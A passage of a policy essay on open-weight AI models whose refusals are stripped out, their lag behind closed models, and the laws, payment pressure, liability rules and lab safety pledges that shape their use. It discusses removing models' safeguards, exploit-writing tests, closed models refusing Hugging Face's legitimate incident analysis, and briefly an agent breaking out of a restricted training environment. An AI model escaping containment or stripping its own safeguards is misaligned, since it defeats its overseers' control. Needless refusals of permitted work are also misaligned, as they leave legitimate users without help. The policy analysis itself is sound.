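*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the general lag has shrunk since 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. But it has changed little since late 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, although the two used different tests.

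Short measured lags may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. The leading open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and that figure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

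These lags apply to the largest open models, but most people who run a modified model at home use a much smaller one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. Home users therefore get lower quality than people who rent servers, but the performance of a year-old frontier model is good enough for many tasks.

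### How a smaller gap changes the choice

As the first section showed, a user who must pick one product leaves sooner when the rival's quality improves. The rival's quality matters much less to a user who splits her use between the two. In that section's example with free products, splitting is worthwhile once the constraint blocks 12.5 percent of her uses. Raising the rival's quality from 80 to 95 lowers that threshold only to 10.5 percent, while cutting the switching cost from 10 to 2, with quality still at 80, lowers it to 2.5 percent. Easier installation should therefore increase splitting more than better models do, which fits 10a Labs' finding about applications.

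The calculation assumes that a weaker model is still somewhat useful for the blocked task. That is true of erotic fiction but often false of cyberattacks, because a model without safeguards is useless to an attacker if it can't write a working exploit. Once an open model can write one, it becomes much more useful to him, even if closed models have moved further ahead in the meantime. For such tasks, the lag measures how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a new ability from attackers. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws first.

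### The case that modified models add risk

Stokel-Walker (2026), writing for the AI news site Transformer, reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open model, in September 2026. The model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with open models and has an interest in presenting them as dangerous, but in October Epoch AI reported a similar ability to write exploits. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

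Evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. An NPR report from Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worried more about models encouraging people than about the information they provide. Some modified models respond to a plan for an attack with cheerful praise, which could push an isolated person further toward violence.

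How much risk a modified model adds depends on what else is available. OpenAI used this reasoning when it released open models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in biology. The argument was reasonable for that model, but it doesn't extend to later ones. By 2026 Anthropic considered its best closed models dangerous enough to restrict, and an open model that lags them by half a year could eventually reach the same level. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

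An unmodified open model may also help an attacker. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, would help develop exploits even with its safeguards in place. Removing the refusals from such a model adds less risk than the compliance figures suggest, because the original already allows some of the most worrying uses. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

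### The case for open weights

The AI company Hugging Face needed to analyze evidence of an attack on its systems in July 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to examine it, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is splitting by a legitimate user under time pressure, and the engineer who tests his employer's network could do the same. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls that overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

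Open weights have other benefits. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a specific task, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model usually didn't get as far. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that studies of the wider economic benefits are limited.

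Most of these benefits come from access to the weights, not from the removal of refusals. A hospital can keep its records private with an ordinary open model. The case for removing refusals is narrower. Police can use modified models to simulate terrorist plots, and security researchers can use them to study attacks. The developer of one tool for removing refusals also told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, that would "lock in power structure forever". He is concerned about a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and some critics of Anthropic's selective access programs raise a similar objection. But this concern is a stronger argument for letting people write what they like than for helping them hack a hospital's network.

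The two cases are hard to separate in practice, because a developer who releases weights for privacy and research also makes the modified version possible. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which models are too capable to release and whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. The lag before an open model catches up doesn't settle the second question, because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, it differs from the time before someone carries out an attack or installs a defense.

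### Safeguards meant to survive release

Refusal training holds up poorly when people modify open-weight models. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, while modified models complied with more than 75 percent. Training had taught the original models to withhold the answers but had not removed the knowledge needed to produce them.

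Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. NPR reports early research in which omitting content on making biological weapons made a model give potentially harmful information less often. Filtering should be harder to undo than a refusal, because a person who removes the refusals still has to supply the missing knowledge. But someone who already has the relevant documents could train the model on them or include them in a request, so filtering works best against people who don't know what information they need.

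Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also hurts legitimate users. A model trained on little information about dangerous viruses is less useful to a vaccine developer, and verified access can't restore what was left out of training. Cybersecurity would be even harder to filter, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people use open models.

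The share of modified models that were based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent after March 2025. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialized training may embed its safeguards more deeply, which would make them harder to remove. The decline is weak evidence for this, because people may have preferred to modify more popular models.

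## Which policies change what users and developers do

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no technical safeguard reliably stops people from removing the model's refusals. Policy can still change who offers unconstrained rivals, how good they are and what they cost to use.

The first section's inequality assumed that the rival blocks nothing. Suppose it blocks a share g of the user's desired uses. Leaving then recovers only the difference, and she leaves when

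(f − g)·d > s + k + (q_c − q_u) − (p_c − p_u)

In the first example, d was 100 and the right-hand side was 35. A user whose product blocked 40 percent of her uses would leave for a rival that blocked nothing, but she would stay if the rival blocked 10 percent. If both products refused the same requests, she would also gain nothing by splitting her requests between them. A law that imposes the same safeguards on every developer is an attempt to raise g.

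### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this group includes models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

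Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, which share the same core template according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In effect from | Must the developer reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | August 2025 | Yes, but it chooses the safeguards |
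| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Only as its own published framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Only as its own published framework promises |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Same, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, but sets no minimum for what their models must refuse. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. It therefore won't change whether users can get erotica or an undressed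 photograph of a classmate.

New York came closer to regulating the product itself. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before the law took effect, and the final version dropped that ban and closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

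Illinois added the audits, but they test whether each company has followed its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with a weak framework could therefore pass while one with a demanding framework failed. Crash tests, by contrast, changed cars partly because the testers drove every model into the same barrier. Illinois can also fine a company only up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), which is small for companies of this size. At its May 2026 annual rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 11 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own commitments might hurt it more than the fine, especially with business customers.

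The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts some capable rivals. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn little, even if the model is nearly as capable as one that earns billions. New York first defined large developers by computing and switched to revenue when it amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### How the laws treat open and modified models

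The EU exempts open-weight models without systemic risk from some of its documentation duties. LexBlog explains that, to qualify, a model's license must let people use the model for any purpose, alter it and pass on the altered version. The developer may verify users' identities before letting them download it. But a verified user can lawfully give the weights to anyone, so the check is unlikely to stop a determined person for long.

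Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Removing refusals takes far less. For example, if a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, retraining it on 10 million more would use about 1/1,500,000 of the original computing, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

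A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". This is sensible for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of risk when a small amount can remove the main safeguard. The Commission has some discretion, because it judges case by case what counts as a significant change (Technology's Legal Edge (2025)). It could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, though a court might disagree.

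New York's governor also addressed modified models in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The memo lets a developer that reports an incident involving a modified model explain the limits of what it knows. This is fair to the developer but does nothing about whoever modified the model.

It is too early to measure how these laws affect users' choices. One early, discouraging hint is that the supply of modified models began to grow much faster in November 2025, three months after the EU's duties took effect.

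### Payment firms, hosts and Civitai

Civitai is a website for sharing AI models that generate images. Some of these models reproduce a particular person's likeness, and people used them to make sexual images of that person without their consent. Civitai also sells an on-site currency called Buzz, which lets users generate images without running a model themselves.

In the spring of 2025, payment firms pressed Civitai to restrict its content. The site banned several kinds of sexual material and stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor left anyway, a day earlier than announced (Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*). Civitai then banned models of real people, telling users that new payment partners required this to continue talks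 and also citing new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Many of the models remained available because users organized to archive them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Other users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a competing site. 404 Media (2025) reported that Tensor.Art also restricted depictions of celebrities that July, under pressure from payment processors.

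The ban mostly removed convenience. On Civitai, a user could pick a person's likeness and pay to generate a picture within minutes. A user who gets the file from an archive has to run the model himself or find a service that will. This raises k, the switching cost in the inequality, and probably deters many casual users. It does not deter people who already run models at home. The effect on victims is unknown, because 404 Media counted files and nobody has published a count of the images people made before and after the ban.

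Civitai kept both its card payments and its adult content by splitting them between two sites. In October 2025 it turned Civitai Green into a separate site that takes cards and avoids adult material, while the main site would stay "freedom-first" (Civitai (2025)). The payment firms could therefore avoid adult content without ending it.

Payment firms can put pressure on many pornography sites at once, because a few firms handle most online payments and a commercial site can't easily do without them. A regulator such as Ofcom has to find and pursue sites individually. Payment firms have much less power over a hobbyist who gives a model away. Similarly, app stores can remove an app from their listings but can't reach a website or a model on someone's own computer.

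### Laws against particular uses

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The law applies whichever model produced the image, so an offender gains no legal protection by switching models. A ban on the tools would have to distinguish models built to undress people from general image models that someone could adapt to do it. Civitai's models of named people were easy to classify because their labels made their function clear.

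The removal duty still does not cover people who make such images and keep them private. It also depends on victims discovering the image, which may happen only after many people have seen it.

For biological weapons, governments can control a step after the chatbot's answer, the purchase of DNA. In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 1864, which would require companies that make DNA to order, or make the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards. OpenAI endorsed the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). An attacker with a modified model might get good instructions and still be unable to buy the material. Screening reduces what an attacker gains from an unconstrained rival without restricting anyone's chatbot. However, a state law cannot stop attackers from ordering DNA abroad, and some dangerous organisms exist in nature.

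### Who can be sued

People harmed by a hosted chatbot have an obvious defendant, the company that runs it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed and accepted, at that early stage, that she could treat the app as a product. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

When a modified model is used to cause harm, the plaintiff has fewer promising defendants, even though more people were involved. The person who misused the model and the person who removed its refusals may be anonymous or have no money. A website that hosted the model would probably invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields sites from most suits over what users post. The original developer could argue that someone else substantially altered its product after release. In many states that defense fails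 if the maker could have foreseen the alteration, and an AI developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone removing the refusals. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the original product was defective and that it caused the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A start-up that sells an app built on a modified model could therefore be liable, while the hobbyist who posted the model for free probably would not be. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI systems and could hold a business that substantially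 modified one liable as its developer.

If courts can collect only from large companies, liability may widen the gap between f and g. Those companies would make their hosted chatbots refuse more requests to avoid lawsuits, while someone who modifies a model anonymously would have no reason to change anything. But liability also raises s, the private value of a safe product, for a business that might have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, so the travel agency in the first section would pay more for a cautious model.

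Insurers could strengthen this effect, as they did when one saw maker could not get coverage without meeting a voluntary safety standard. So far, some are withdrawing coverage instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion makes a business bear the loss itself but doesn't help it learn which model is safer. A discount for well-tested models would do more, if insurers had enough claims data to price one. Neither exclusions nor discounts would affect someone who runs a modified model at home without insurance.

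### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can reward a constrained product by buying it, as some American cities planned to do for Smith & Wesson. The Pentagon instead penalized Anthropic in early 2026 by designating it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

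Courts have disagreed about whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

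Few military tasks involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so f may have been small. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to permit, so no improvement in the safeguards would have satisfied it. The appeals court's reasoning also applies beyond this constraint, because any company that hosts its own model can influence that model. A buyer who accepts this reasoning has reason to prefer open weights, which no supplier can change after delivery.

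Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't restrict anything these new users do with a chatbot on their phones. The episode shows that some consumers will reward a company for restricting how others use its product, though a free download is weak evidence of lasting loyalty.

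Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.4 percent of its annualized revenue in May. The designation was more dangerous because it could lead other military contractors to avoid Claude. Gun owners had similarly pressured Smith & Wesson through its dealers.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have made safeguard promises that depend on what their competitors do. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology. A model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The fixed date matters because a comparison with current tools would make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous each time a capable open model came out.

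A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model of similar capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

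Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

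There is a reasonable case for such terms. A careful developer that pauses alone may lose customers and influence to a careless one. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, refusing to provide it obstructs engineers and biologists while barely hindering an attacker. A conditional promise can also make agreement easier, because a company risks nothing by offering to stop if others do. Anthropic (2026) says its rewrite is meant to keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent, and the policy now provides for published risk reports and external review.

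Critics see the change as a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI lab's safety promises worthless. The original pledge was valuable mainly because Anthropic was supposed to keep it even when competition made that difficult. The new one depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its lead and of the danger, and commercial pressure could affect both judgments.

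OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that the least careful company could set the level of safeguards for every developer with the same clause. Suppose that safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100, that OpenAI's score 90, and that a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 50. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could drop to 51, and other developers with the same clause could follow. A single rival can loosen OpenAI's commitment, just as any one company could trigger New Jersey's smart gun law. Smith & Wesson's promise, by contrast, would have become stricter if its eight largest competitors had agreed. The main protection against such a decline is the requirement that overall risk must not increase, and OpenAI decides whether that requirement is met.

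State laws could make the clause harder to abuse. An Illinois auditor could check whether OpenAI had met its own conditions before lowering a safeguard. But OpenAI could rewrite the framework first, and the auditor would then check it against the new version.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common yardstick for how capable models are becoming. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

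perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules so they don't fall behind. As evidence that acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage, they cited September, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a restricted training environment.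 But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its chief science officer published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It doesn't capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could keep improving its product with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game.

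OpenAI's published perplexity scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

Mowshowitz also points out that perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 500. The model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while the one that uses 200 longer tokens has a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2. Calculating the score per character on an agreed text would fix this particular problem.

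The exchange is modest evidence that conditional cooperation can work. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later. But sharing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and neither company has yet accepted a limit.

A binding limit would hold down both q_c and q_u for the companies that joined, so none of them would lose customers by waiting. But developers outside the agreement could catch up. The best open models trail the closed ones by three or four months on general skills. If closed developers stopped at a limit for six months while open developers kept their pace, the open models would reach the limit before the pause ended. Open developers might also slow down, to the extent that they learn from the closed models' answers.

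Government has so far left such promises voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had called for a stronger measure, asking the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

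### The cost of closing off alternatives

Policies that make switching harder also affect people with good reasons to switch. If websites had to verify everyone who downloads a capable model, they would hold a record of who runs AI privately. The therapist who used a model at home to protect his patients might accept that, but many people would not. Most adults in the age-check experiment described earlier gave up when asked for government identification.

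Pressure from payment firms can harm people well outside its original target. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how payment firms' demands on Itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, affected artists and developers who had nothing to do with sexual deepfakes. An artist who loses card payments may have nobody to appeal to, whereas a legislature that bans certain images has to define them, and a defendant can challenge the law in court.

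Strict rules for every model would also favor the largest companies, as Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates suggest. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that laws on frontier safety should not become "open-weights policy by another name", partly because such laws could entrench incumbents. His objection is somewhat more credible because OpenAI mostly sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. OpenAI also supports the three state laws, whose revenue thresholds limit the burden on small firms. Those thresholds also leave more unconstrained rivals on the market, so a legislature can't fully avoid favoring large companies without leaving more models unconstrained, or the reverse.

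New York exempts some academic work, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). But a rule that discouraged companies from releasing model weights would also hurt the safety research that depends on them, even if universities were exempt.

Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The state can fine a company that has customers and assets there, but it has little power over a Chinese company that only posts weights online. It could put pressure on American businesses that host the model, which would affect firms that rent access to large models but not someone who had already downloaded a small one. Lehane wants compatible international standards for this reason. Until major countries agree on them, stricter American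 rules may move some use and development abroad, as British age checks moved some viewers to sites that ignored the law.
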